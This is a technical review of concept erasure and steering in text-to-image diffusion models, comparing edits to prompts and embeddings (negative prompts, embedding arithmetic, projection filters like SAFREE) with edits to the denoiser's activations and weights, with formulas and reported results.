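# Editing Conditioning Inputs versus Internal Activations to Steer Generative Models

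## How a prompt steers an image model, and where one can intervene

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The two model families that appear most often in this research, Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux, do this by diffusion. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, and the prompt steers every step.

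Someone who wants an image model to produce less of something can change either the model's input or its image generator. They can reword the prompt or alter the numbers the model converts it into. They can also alter the generator's weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while running). Most work of this kind is concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, which makes a trained model stop producing a chosen concept, such as an object, a person, an artist's style or nudity.

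The motives are mostly legal and ethical. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write that models learn to reproduce explicit content, private material and copyrighted styles from training data scraped from the internet. They also mention deepfakes, which put real people's likenesses into invented scenes. Developers worry about sexual imagery in particular. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, report filtering and adversarial training against non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Some of the same editing tools are also used to reduce social bias, for instance in whom a model depicts when a prompt names a profession.

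A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen the finished pictures, but people who download a model can delete the screening step. The open weights in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) even include a base version meant for further training. Open releases like this are why there is interest in edits that remain in the model when it is downloaded.

### From words to a picture

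In an early version of Stable Diffusion, a tokenizer splits a prompt such as "a harbour at dusk by Van Gogh" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then converts the tokens into embeddings, one vector per token. The encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The vector for "Gogh" also contains information about the words before it. The list of vectors is the conditioning signal, the only information about the prompt that reaches the rest of the model.

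The picture begins as noise, though not as noisy pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a small grid and expand it again, and ran the diffusion on the grid. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels the grid measures 64 by 64, with four numbers in each cell. The denoiser, in this case a convolutional network of the type known as a U-Net, takes the noisy grid and the embeddings and predicts the noise. Training minimises

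$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the grid at step $t$, $c$ the embeddings, $\epsilon$ the noise that the trainers mixed into a real image's grid, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a denoiser with weights $\theta$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over images with their captions, noise samples and steps. To generate a picture, a sampler removes part of the predicted noise, feeds the result back to the denoiser and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. The autoencoder then expands the final grid into an image.

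Text and image meet in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Each one computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c.$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features at that layer, with one vector per position in the grid. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices that produce queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and $d$ is the length of a query or key, used to scale the products into a workable range. The layer compares each position's query with every token's key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) describes the output as a weighted average of the values. For a patch of sky, most of the weight might go to "dusk". Stable Diffusion repeats this at grid resolutions of 64, 32, 16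 and 8, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), so the prompt affects both coarse layout and detail.

The keys and values come from the text alone, and the queries from the image. The same $c$ enters every layer at every step. So if an edit made the embeddings of the Van Gogh prompt identical to those of "a harbour at dusk by a painter", the denoiser would produce the same picture for both from the same starting noise. But the edit would not change the weights that let the model produce Van Gogh's style, so any other vector that activates them could bring the style back.

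The text encoder contributes less than its size suggests, at least in newer models. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's embedding with an average over unrelated sentences in which the word stood at the same position. This keeps the word's meaning and position but removes the information the encoder had added from the rest of the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and a small FLUX.2, the images were on par with those from the full embeddings, even for prompts about counting or spatial relations. They conclude that the image model itself decodes the complex language. If so, a concept that a prompt spells out through several harmless words may form only inside the denoiser, and an edit that targets a single embedding for that concept would miss it.

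### Guidance

Most diffusion models amplify the prompt's influence with a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly replace the condition with an empty token, $\varnothing$, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At each generation step the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the results:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

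The number $w$ sets the guidance strength. At $w=0$, the result $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is just the conditional prediction. As $w$ grows, $\tilde{\epsilon}$ moves further from the network's prediction without a prompt, and the images follow the condition more closely but vary less. Kim and Qi write the same rule with a scale $\alpha=1+w$, as most software does, so a typical Stable Diffusion setting of 7.5 means $w=6.5$.

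One can also intervene by replacing the empty token with a negative prompt, which names the unwanted concept so that the formula subtracts it. Some newer models don't allow this in normal use. FLUX.1 [schnell], a distilled model trained to imitate the equally large FLUX.1 [pro] in far fewer steps, runs without the second prediction. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) point out in *SHIFT*, a paper on erasing concepts from Flux at run time, that this also hampers erasure methods that rely on negative guidance during fine-tuning.

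### Newer models mix text and image

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, replaced the U-Net with a transformer and cross-attention with joint attention. The text tokens and image tokens form one sequence, and each kind has its own queries, keys and values:

$$Q=[Q_{\text{text}};Q_{\text{img}}],\quad K=[K_{\text{text}};K_{\text{img}}],\quad V=[V_{\text{text}};V_{\text{img}}]$$

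The semicolons mean that one block of rows is stacked on the other. The attention formula is the same as before, but its output now updates both parts. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes the older design as one in which static text embeddings enter through one-way cross-attention. Here the text representation changes in every layer, partly in response to the half-finished image. The joint design did better than a transformer with cross-attention in the paper's comparison on a common dataset, which helps explain why later models adopted it.

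FLUX.1 follows this plan and has two text encoders. In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) reconstructed the details from the source code. T5, a language model from Google, supplies a vector for each token, and CLIP supplies a single pooled vector for the whole prompt. *NanoFLUX* (2026) puts the T5 encoder at 5 billion parameters and the CLIP encoder at 120 million. The T5 tokens pass with the image tokens through 19 double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and image, and then through 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. At the end the model discards the text tokens and decodes the image.

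FLUX.1 instead adds the pooled vector to an encoding of the current denoising step, and each block uses the sum to compute scales, shifts and gates. Scales multiply the normalised activations, shifts offset them, and gates set how strongly a layer's output counts, as *DifFRACT* (2026) describes for the double-stream blocks. The prompt therefore adjusts the computation in every block, as well as being part of the denoiser's input.

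This makes it hard to separate input from internals. Changing the T5 or CLIP output before the first block is clearly an edit to the conditioning signal, but the text tokens after block ten are both the prompt's representation and the denoiser's activations. Konovalova and colleagues edit these tokens and the pooled vector together. One of their tests suggests that the pooled vector carries little information on its own. When they set the steering inside the transformer to zero, which under the paper's default settings leaves only the pooled vector edited, prompts for the cartoon dog Snoopy still gave images that matched "Snoopy" nearly as well as before (a score of 26.5 against 28.0). Steering the tokens too lowered the score to 16.7. This is consistent with the remark in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper that a pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the text.

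The design has kept changing. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists a single text encoder for FLUX.2, the language model Mistral, and no CLIP, so one cannot assume that it has the pooled route. A smaller version, FLUX.2 Klein, uses the language model Qwen3 and has five double-stream and twenty single-stream blocks, according to *ImageTTS* (2026). FLUX.2 also wraps the user's words in a fixed chat template. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the template's tokens outweighed all the user's words combined at 99.8% of the points it measured in the attention layers, and argues that those tokens store the prompt's meaning. If so, editing only the word embeddings could miss much of that meaning. This is in tension with the finding of Spingarn and colleagues that embeddings without context are enough, though they tested FLUX.2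 Klein, which has a different encoder.

Erasure research lags behind these developments. Black Forest Labs published *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* on 3 December 2026. Konovalova and colleagues tested on FLUX.1, released in August 2024, and many of the methods they compare against were first developed on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Two questions that sort the methods

Kim and Qi group erasure methods by technique into fine-tuning, which adjusts weights through repeated training steps; closed-form edits, which compute new weights from a formula; and interventions at run time. Two other distinctions are more useful for comparing edits to inputs with edits to internals: whether the edit changes the conditioning signal or the denoiser's computation, and whether it is applied each time the model runs or stored in the weights.

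| | Changes the conditioning signal (input-side edit) | Changes the denoiser's computation (internal edit) |
|---|---|---|
| **Applied at run time** | ORES: a language model rewrites the prompt. SAFREE: a projection removes unwanted content from the embeddings. | SHIFT: steering vectors shift the activations (and the pooled embedding as well). |
| **Stored in weights** | Safe-CLIP and AdvUnlearn: retrained text encoders. ReFACT: a closed-form edit to the text encoder. | ESD: fine-tuning of the denoiser. UCE: a closed-form edit to the cross-attention matrices. |

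The answer to the second question largely determines who can undo the edit. A run-time edit protects only as long as the operator controls the software; Konovalova and colleagues state that SHIFT is for hosted models and leaves the concept in the weights. The answer to the first question affects how much of the model's ability to draw the concept remains. The denoiser keeps that ability in full after any input-side edit, but it may or may not after an internal edit, and only recovery tests can show which.

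Retraining the text encoder, in the lower left cell, is hard to classify. It changes weights, so by technique it belongs with fine-tuning the denoiser. But its effect is on the signal, because the new encoder maps "Van Gogh" to roughly the embedding that the old one gave to "artist", and the denoiser stays the same. Kim and Qi count this as a strength, because the same encoder can be plugged into any other image model that uses CLIP. However, the original CLIP is public, so anyone who has the model's files can swap it back in. A retrained encoder therefore counts here as an input-side edit, even though its weights have changed.

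Two other kinds of method do not fit neatly into the grid. UCE rewrites $W_K$ and $W_V$, which belong to the denoiser but act only on the text embeddings, so it is an internal edit in location but close to an input-side edit in effect. Safe Latent Diffusion changes the guidance formula, which determines how the sampler combines the denoiser's predictions, and leaves the prompt's embeddings and the denoiser's weights unchanged.

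### What a good edit must do, and how to measure it

An edit has to suppress the target concept. Researchers usually test this by generating images from prompts that ask for the concept, or tend to produce it, and counting how often an automatic classifier finds it. For nudity, the standard prompt set is I2P, which has 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and a common detector is NudeNet. NudeNet detects body parts, so one image can add several detections to the total. Konovalova and colleagues counted 612 detections with unedited FLUX.1 [schnell] and 105 with SHIFT. Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" is, despite its name, the share of images in which the classifier still finds the concept, so a lower rate is better.

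The edit should also hold up when someone tries to get round it. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of deliberate recovery attempts that bring the concept back:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f\big(G'(a_i)\big)=\text{erased concept}\right]$$

Here $G'$ is the edited model, $a_1,\dots,a_N$ are the attacks (often prompts that an algorithm has tuned), $f$ is the classifier, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. An ASR describes a model against one attack method, so a low ASR can mean a robust edit or a weak attack.

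Removing a concept should leave the model's other concepts intact. Retention is the degree to which the edited model still produces them. The hardest to preserve are those similar to the target, such as other post-Impressionists when removing Van Gogh, or other cartoon characters when removing Snoopy. One can measure retention by running a classifier on generated images of these similar concepts, or by using the CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text, usually multiplied by 100. A higher score means a closer match.

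For image quality the common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. A standard vision network converts every image into a vector; each collection then has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\text{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal. Zero means that the two collections have the same mean and covariance. When the second collection consists of real photographs, a low FID indicates realistic, varied output. Many erasure papers use the photographs and captions of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. By that test SHIFT, when erasing nudity, costs almost nothing: FID rose from 31.6 to 31.9, and the CLIP score fell from 31.6 to 31.5.

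Such averages can hide changes to related concepts, since few everyday captions come near the erased one. Konovalova and colleagues also erased Snoopy and tested related concepts, this time measuring FID against the unedited model's own images. The CLIP score for "Snoopy" halved, from 28.0 to 14.4. The score for "dog" fell only from 24.6 to 24.4, yet the FID was 65 for dogs and 72 for Mickey Mouse. FID runs high on small sets of images, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the edited model drew recognisable dogs that differed from the unedited model's. Whether that counts as damage depends on whether the user wanted the same dog as before or would accept any dog.

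## Editing the conditioning signal: the mathematics and the tests of it

An input-side edit leaves the denoiser able to draw the concept, so the edit works only if nothing in the new signal causes the denoiser to draw it. People have tried writing an instruction into the prompt, supplying a negative prompt, adding or subtracting vectors, and projecting the concept out of the embeddings. Each approach assumes something about how the text encoder and the denoiser represent concepts, and researchers have tested several of these assumptions directly.

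### Plain instructions

Chatbots will often avoid a subject when a user tells them to. *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same approach works on image models. The prompts began with a sentence such as "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" and then requested a picture of the same concept. The models still produced portraits of van Gogh and pictures with his brushwork and colours.

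For the instruction to work, the text encoder would have to move the prompt's embedding away from the concept. Zhang and colleagues wrote this condition as

$$\cos\big(E(p_{\text{forget}}),E(p_c)\big)<\cos\big(E(p_{\text{base}}),E(p_c)\big)$$

where $E$ is the text encoder, $p_c$ a plain description such as "a photo of Van Gogh", $p_{\text{base}}$ the request without the instruction and $p_{\text{forget}}$ the request with it. They tried ten concepts on the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The instruction lowered the similarity by only 0.045 on average. A control prompt that merely repeated the concept, with no mention of forgetting, ended up about as close to the description, so most of the drop probably comes from rewording. Deleting the concept's own words lowered the similarity by 0.241, while deleting words like "forget" and "anything" changed it by just 0.027.

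The effect on the images was even smaller. For every concept and type of prompt, Zhang and colleagues generated eight images and used CLIP to compare them with the plain description. The average similarity fell by 0.0006, and 40% of the concepts did not move in the intended direction.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention the denoiser gave to each group of words. At every denoising step, they added up the attention weights on the group's tokens and averaged the total over the image. When the prompt included the instruction, the concept words' average share across all steps fell by about 0.004. The instruction's words received a noticeable share, so the denoiser was not simply ignoring them.

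The cross-attention formula suggests why that isn't enough. Softmax weights are always positive, so the token "forget" can add its value vector to the average and slightly reduce the weight on "Gogh", but it can't make that weight negative. The negation would have to happen either in the text encoder, before the prompt reaches the denoiser, or in the nonlinear layers that follow cross-attention.

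One could object that these prompts contradict themselves by asking the model to forget Van Gogh and then draw him. Zhang and colleagues also tried a single request for an image that does not rely on anything associated with the artist, which also failed, though they show only a few examples. They add that the results may not carry over to models whose text conditioning works differently from CLIP's.

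A much larger benchmark covers some of those models and uses prompts without the contradiction. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, wrote about 760,000 pairs of prompts, such as one with an ambulance on a rural road and one stating that no ambulance is there. They rendered some 152,000 of these pairs on three open models. Three vision models then scored, from 0 to 1, how clearly the object appeared in each image, and the negation sensitivity of a pair is

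$$\text{NSI}=R^{+}-R^{-}$$

where $R^+$ is the median score under the positive prompt and $R^-$ the score under the negated one. A generator that always followed the negation would score 1. FLUX.2 Klein scored 0.038, Qwen-Image-2512 scored 0.031 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.020. FLUX.2 Klein reads its prompts through the language model Qwen3, so an outdated CLIP encoder can't be the whole explanation. On matched prompts OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 did better, at 0.093 against an average of 0.027 for the open models, but that is still close to zero.

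These scores somewhat exaggerate the failure. In more than 70% of the pairs, the vision models did not confidently detect the object even under the positive prompt, which pulls the difference towards zero. Human judges reviewing a sample from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image counted 6.2% of the pairs as clean successes, compared with 0.5% by the automatic measure. But they still saw the unwanted object in 87% of the images from negated prompts.

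FLUX.2's score depended on how the prompt expressed negation. It scored 0.058 when the prompt used an ordinary word with the opposite meaning ("dirty" for "clean"), 0.029 when it used a negative prefix, as in "unlit", and 0.027 when it used "no" or "not". So it is better to describe the wanted scene than to use negation. This supports rewriting the prompt, as ORES does, although the rewriter then has to recognise every way of asking for the concept.

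### Negative prompts

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. Write $\epsilon^+$ for the denoiser's prediction with the user's prompt, $\epsilon^-$ for its prediction with the negative prompt and $\epsilon^{\varnothing}$ for its prediction with the empty one. The guidance rule becomes

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=(1+w)\,\epsilon^{+}-w\,\epsilon^{-}=\epsilon^{+}+w\,(\epsilon^{+}-\epsilon^{-}).$$

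The second form, which *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) uses, starts from the ordinary prediction and moves further away from the negative one. Adding and subtracting $w\,\epsilon^{\varnothing}$ shows what has changed compared with normal guidance:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\underbrace{\epsilon^{+}+w\,(\epsilon^{+}-\epsilon^{\varnothing})}_{\text{ordinary guidance}}-\;w\,(\epsilon^{-}-\epsilon^{\varnothing}).$$

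The last term removes what the negative prompt would have contributed if it had been the user's request. Both parts have the same strength $w$, so in this basic form one can't push harder against the concept without also pushing harder towards the prompt. Instead of the noise, many newer models predict a velocity, which is the direction in which to move the noisy image. *VSF* (2025) gives the rule for these models, which has the same form.

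What the formula subtracts is a prediction, and each prediction is a full grid of numbers that the denoiser has computed from the current noisy image. This would amount to subtracting words only if the denoiser were linear. Suppose that $\epsilon(c)=Ac+b$ for some matrix $A$ and vector $b$. Then

$$(1+w)(Ac^{+}+b)-w(Ac^{-}+b)=A\big((1+w)\,c^{+}-w\,c^{-}\big)+b,$$

and one could get the same picture by subtracting the negative prompt's embedding from the user's. Real denoisers are strongly nonlinear, so the two operations differ. With "glasses" as the negative prompt, the sampler subtracts the glasses that the denoiser would draw at this moment, in the place where it would draw them. If the other prediction has glasses somewhere else, the subtraction misses.

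In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied when this cancellation happens by tracking which parts of the image each word attended to in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 denoising steps. The word "glasses" attended to the woman's face within the first four steps when it was in the user's prompt, but not until the eighth when it was a negative prompt. The two predictions interact only through the image they share, so the negative prompt cannot attend to a face until one has formed. Over ten pairs of prompts, the attention of negative nouns, relative to the matching word in the user's prompt, peaked around step 5, while that of adjectives such as "ugly" levelled off around step 10.

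Applying a negative prompt early can produce the object it was meant to exclude. In some cases where the model would not otherwise have drawn glasses, using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps produced glasses in the final picture. Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation and explain it by two effects.

The first is the inducing effect. On a plain background, subtracting the pattern of a tower leaves a tower-shaped mark, much as adding the pattern would. The denoiser sees the mark and its ordinary prediction begins to lean towards a tower. To check this, Ban and colleagues calculated how much of the positive prediction lies along the negative one,

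$$P^{(t)}=\frac{\langle\epsilon_{+}^{(t)},\epsilon_{-}^{(t)}\rangle}{\lVert\epsilon_{-}^{(t)}\rVert^{2}}\;\epsilon_{-}^{(t)},$$

once for a run with the negative prompt in force and once for a run without it. The component was larger with the negative prompt, on average over ten random seeds for each of five prompt pairs.

The second is the momentum effect, in which predictions at neighbouring steps point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.995 during the first 25 steps. While the negative prompt stays on, subtracting it keeps cancelling the tendency towards the tower. If the negative prompt is removed after a few steps, that tendency remains unopposed. The high similarity is weaker evidence for momentum than it appears, because most of what the denoiser predicts at each step is the same random noise. It doesn't show that the small part of the prediction responsible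 for the tower also persists.

A negative prompt started at the first step took about ten steps to remove one object. Started at the sixth, it took about four, and started after step 11, it no longer worked. Ban and colleagues therefore applied negative prompts only from step 5 to step 15. On captions from six datasets, with GPT-4V as judge, this removed the object in 54% of cases, against 63% when the negative prompt was on throughout. (The caption of their table reverses these two figures, but the ratio in the table fits only this reading.) However, GPT-4V judged the picture from the shorter window to be closer to the original in 83% of comparisons.

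Guidance distillation causes a different problem. It trains a student network to produce in one pass the guided result for which the original model needs two. If the guidance scale is fixed, the student learns

$$g(c)=(1+w)\,\epsilon(c)-w\,\epsilon(\varnothing)$$

as a single function, and there is no longer a separate second prediction to replace. One can run the student twice anyway and apply the formula on top, with a new strength $w'$, but this compounds the guidance:

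$$(1+w')\,g(c^{+})-w'g(c^{-})=(1+w)\big[(1+w')\,\epsilon^{+}-w'\epsilon^{-}\big]-w\,\epsilon^{\varnothing}.$$

With both strengths at 6.5, the positive prediction gets a weight of 56 instead of the usual 7.5, far outside the range people normally use. A small $w'$ avoids this, but it weakens the suppression and still doubles the computation. Distilled models also tend to finish in a handful of steps, which leaves little room for a method that needed about five steps to find its target in Ban and colleagues' experiments.

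Two of the proposed replacements move the subtraction into the attention layers. *Normalized Attention Guidance* extrapolates between attention features, and *VSF* (Value Sign Flip) reverses the sign of the values that come from the negative prompt. This provides the subtraction that a plain instruction lacks. But both methods change the denoiser's activations, so they are internal edits that take their target from a prompt.

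### Embedding arithmetic

Adding a vector to the embeddings is more direct. The usual recipe takes $K$ pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a smiling person" and "a photo of a frowning person", and averages the differences between their embeddings:

$$v=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[E(p_k^{+})-E(p_k^{-})\big],\qquad e'=e+\alpha v.$$

The steering vector $v$ is the difference of the two means, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move the prompt's embedding $e$ along it. A negative $\alpha$ moves $e$ in the opposite direction.

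The recipe assumes that an embedding is roughly a sum of one part for the concept and another for everything else, $E(p)\approx z(p)+r(p)$. Under that assumption

$$v\approx(\bar{z}^{+}-\bar{z}^{-})+(\bar{r}^{+}-\bar{r}^{-}),$$

where the bars are averages over the prompts on each side. The second bracket vanishes only if the two sets of prompts match in every other respect. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, give an example in which they don't. When the pairs contrasted young women with old men, the resulting age vector also changed people's gender. Using "a young person" and "an old person", and averaging only over the tokens for "young" and "old", mostly separated the two.

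#### When can concepts be added?

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, worked out when such a sum exists. They treat a prompt as a probability distribution over concepts. "A person" leaves the sex open, for instance, while "a man" fixes it. Let $Z$ be the concept to change and $W$ the ones to keep, with distributions $Q_Z$ and $Q_W$ that can vary independently. A representation is arithmetically composable if

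$$\text{Rep}(Q_ZQ_W)=\text{Rep}_Z(Q_Z)+\text{Rep}_W(Q_W),$$

with each term in its own fixed subspace, so that changing $Z$ affects one subspace and leaves the other alone.

They proved that this holds for the score, $\nabla_y\log p(y\mid x)$, after subtracting a fixed baseline. The score is the direction in which to change an image $y$ to make it more probable given the prompt $x$. The proof requires causal separability, their term for the condition that the part of the image showing $Z$ does not depend on the value of $W$, or the reverse. If this condition holds, the image's probability is a product of a factor for $Z$, a factor for $W$ and a remainder. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the score is the sum of the three terms' gradients.

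Sex and species do not meet the condition, because no part of a picture shows "male" independently of the species. A male deer has antlers, for example, and a man does not. Wang and colleagues tried the edit on this example, and it failed.

Where the condition does hold, one can replace the concept part and leave the rest:

$$s_{\text{edit}}=(I-\Pi_Z)\,s[x_{\text{orig}}]+\Pi_Z\,s[x_{\text{new}}].$$

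Here $\Pi_Z$ is the projection onto the concept's subspace. Differences between the scores of a few prompts, such as "a man" and "a woman", span that subspace, and a concept with $L$ possible values needs at most $L-1$ dimensions. To test this, Wang and colleagues chose 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters preferred the edited image 48% of the time, the image from a direct prompt 16% of the time, and the image made by adding the style's score without a projection 16% of the time. In the remaining cases they found all three bad.

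The score is the denoiser's noise prediction, up to a factor that depends on the step. The theorem is therefore about arithmetic on noise predictions. Negative prompts do this arithmetic crudely, by subtracting a whole prediction instead of its component in one subspace. The theorem does not cover prompt embeddings, which pass through a nonlinear denoiser before they affect the image, so whether concepts also combine additively in embedding space has to be tested by experiment.

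#### Steering gender and race

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, ran such experiments on bias in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They built vectors for gender and race from ten professions and added them to CLIP's pooled embedding. For each picture, they drew a vector at random from the desired mix, so a set of nurse pictures varied even though each picture got only one vector.

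The directions were entangled. The vectors for "male" and "female" had a positive cosine similarity, although one might expect them to be opposites. Sambandham and Schön suggest that both contain something shared, such as the presence of a human subject. If so, subtracting "male" is not the same as adding "female". Adding vectors worked better. The sum of the "white" and "female" vectors had a similarity above 0.87 to the vector built from "white female" prompts, as did the sums for the other combinations to their corresponding vectors. For most combinations, the sum and the purpose-built vector produced the intended group at rates less than 3% apart.

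The edit also worked only within a range of strengths. On FLUX.1-dev, pictures of carpenters switched to women at $\alpha\approx0.75$ and pictures of nurses to men at about 1.5. Beyond 3.0, the people stopped looking like carpenters or nurses. The table shows results for mechanics and nurses at $\alpha=1.25$, with 100 images each. The paper lists mechanics among the ten professions used to make the vectors, so only the results for nurses clearly test a new profession. Diversity is the entropy of a classifier's labels, where 0 means all the images fall in one group and 1 means an even mix. Coherence is the average confidence of three other models that the image shows the profession.

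| FLUX.1-dev | Mechanic: gender | Mechanic: race | Mechanic: coherence | Nurse: gender | Nurse: race | Nurse: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Gender vectors | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Combined gender and race vectors | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

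The averaging matters, since a gender vector computed from mechanics alone left 96% of carpenters male, presumably because the embedding of "mechanic" already implies a man, so adding "male" hardly changes it. The edit also shifts everyone in a picture the same way, which is a problem for group scenes.

Editing the pooled vector is enough here, but when Konovalova and colleagues edited only that vector, FLUX.1 went on drawing Snoopy nearly as well as before. This is probably because the word "nurse" leaves gender open, so a small edit can decide it, whereas "Snoopy" is explicit in the T5 tokens, which the edit did not touch. If so, edits to the pooled vector would suit attributes that the prompt doesn't mention better than they suit erasure, which usually targets concepts named in the prompt.

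#### Choosing tokens and directions

Ekin and Gandelsman edit individual tokens, and the result depends largely on which tokens are edited. A language model picks the words to change, for example "man" when the user wants more of a smile. On FLUX.1-dev, they measured gain, which is an automatic judge's score of how far the image moved towards the requested attribute, and drift, which is how far the whole image moved from the original. Steering the chosen tokens gave a gain of 0.38 and a drift of 0.20. Steering only the first token gave 0.15 and 0.06, and steering all of them gave 0.44 and 0.34, so the extra gain came with a lot of unrelated change. FluxSpace, a training-free method that edits the model's activations, reached a gain of 0.15 and stayed closer to the original image. Some methods with trained components reached higher gains, up to 0.75, but on a stronger model built for editing.

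The right strength varies with the concept and the prompt. Ekin and Gandelsman find it by generating about 14 trial images per prompt and adjusting the strengths until the visible changes between neighbouring images are roughly even. This takes about 26 seconds, which is acceptable for a designer using a slider but slow for a filter that has to check every request.

Ekin and Gandelsman also compared their vectors with those from SAEdit, a method that finds directions in text embeddings with a sparse autoencoder. The two methods' directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime". They conclude that several different directions can produce the same effect. This is convenient for adding a concept but could make erasing one harder, because removing one direction might leave another that works just as well. However, the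 comparison covers only two concepts, and SAEdit's edits were weaker in their tests (a gain of 0.18).

Directions can also differ from one prompt to the next. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) looks for them without contrasting prompts. It generates many images from one prompt, takes two at a time, and calculates how the embedding of a chosen word would have to change to turn the first image towards the second. For "elf", the directions might lead to Christmas helpers or to armoured warriors. Each raw direction mixes several changes, so the method separates them with principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of variation, or with a sparse autoencoder. In a toy model with known directions, the recovered space covered at least 94% of the true space for each of three shapes. For circles, it also included extra dimensions, and only 73% of the recovered space was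 correct.

None of these studies tries to erase a concept named in the prompt. They show that one can move an embedding between two opposites, such as young and old, but Van Gogh's style has no opposite to move toward. Vector edits are also limited to what the denoiser can draw. Ekin and Gandelsman could not steer a hand from five fingers to six, because the model drew five even when prompted for six.

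### Projecting a concept out

Subtracting a fixed vector has the further drawback that it changes every prompt by the same amount, whether or not the concept is there. Projection removes only as much of the concept as an embedding contains. Take embeddings with just two coordinates. The target concept points along $u=(1,0)$, and a neighbouring concept that should survive is $n=(0.6,0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The projection that deletes the target direction gives

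$$(I-uu^{\top})\,n=n-(u\cdot n)\,u=(0.6,0.8)-0.6\,(1,0)=(0,0.8).$$

Projection removes the target completely, but it also reduces the neighbour's squared length from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36%. Subtracting $u$ instead would move the neighbour to $(-0.4,0.8)$, which overshoots zero along $u$. Subtraction would also move an unrelated concept from $(0,1)$ to $(-1,1)$, whereas projection leaves it unchanged.

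Deleting the target's direction removes a share $\cos^2\theta$ of a neighbour's squared length, where $\theta$ is the angle between the neighbour and the target. The loss is 4% at a similarity of 0.2 and 81% at 0.9, so the damage falls mainly on the concepts most like the target. Deleting several directions at once, to catch synonyms or alternative directions like those Ekin and Gandelsman found, can only increase the loss.

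SAFREE, from Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, builds a filter on this principle and adds steps to limit the damage. The operator lists phrases for the unwanted concept, and their embeddings become the columns of a matrix $C$. The projection onto the space that they span is

$$P_C=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}.$$

To find out which words of a prompt are responsible, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the others into a vector $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$, and measures the length of the part that lies outside the concept space, $\lVert(I-P_C)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i}\rVert$. If leaving out a word makes this part longer, the word was pulling the prompt towards the concept. SAFREE marks the token when the length exceeds the average for the other tokens by more than 1%, and replaces only the marked tokens with

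$$p_{\text{proj}}=P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p.$$

The matrix $P_I$ projects onto the span of the vectors $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$. It is meant to keep the new embedding similar to ones this prompt could produce, so that the denoiser doesn't receive an input unlike any it was trained on.

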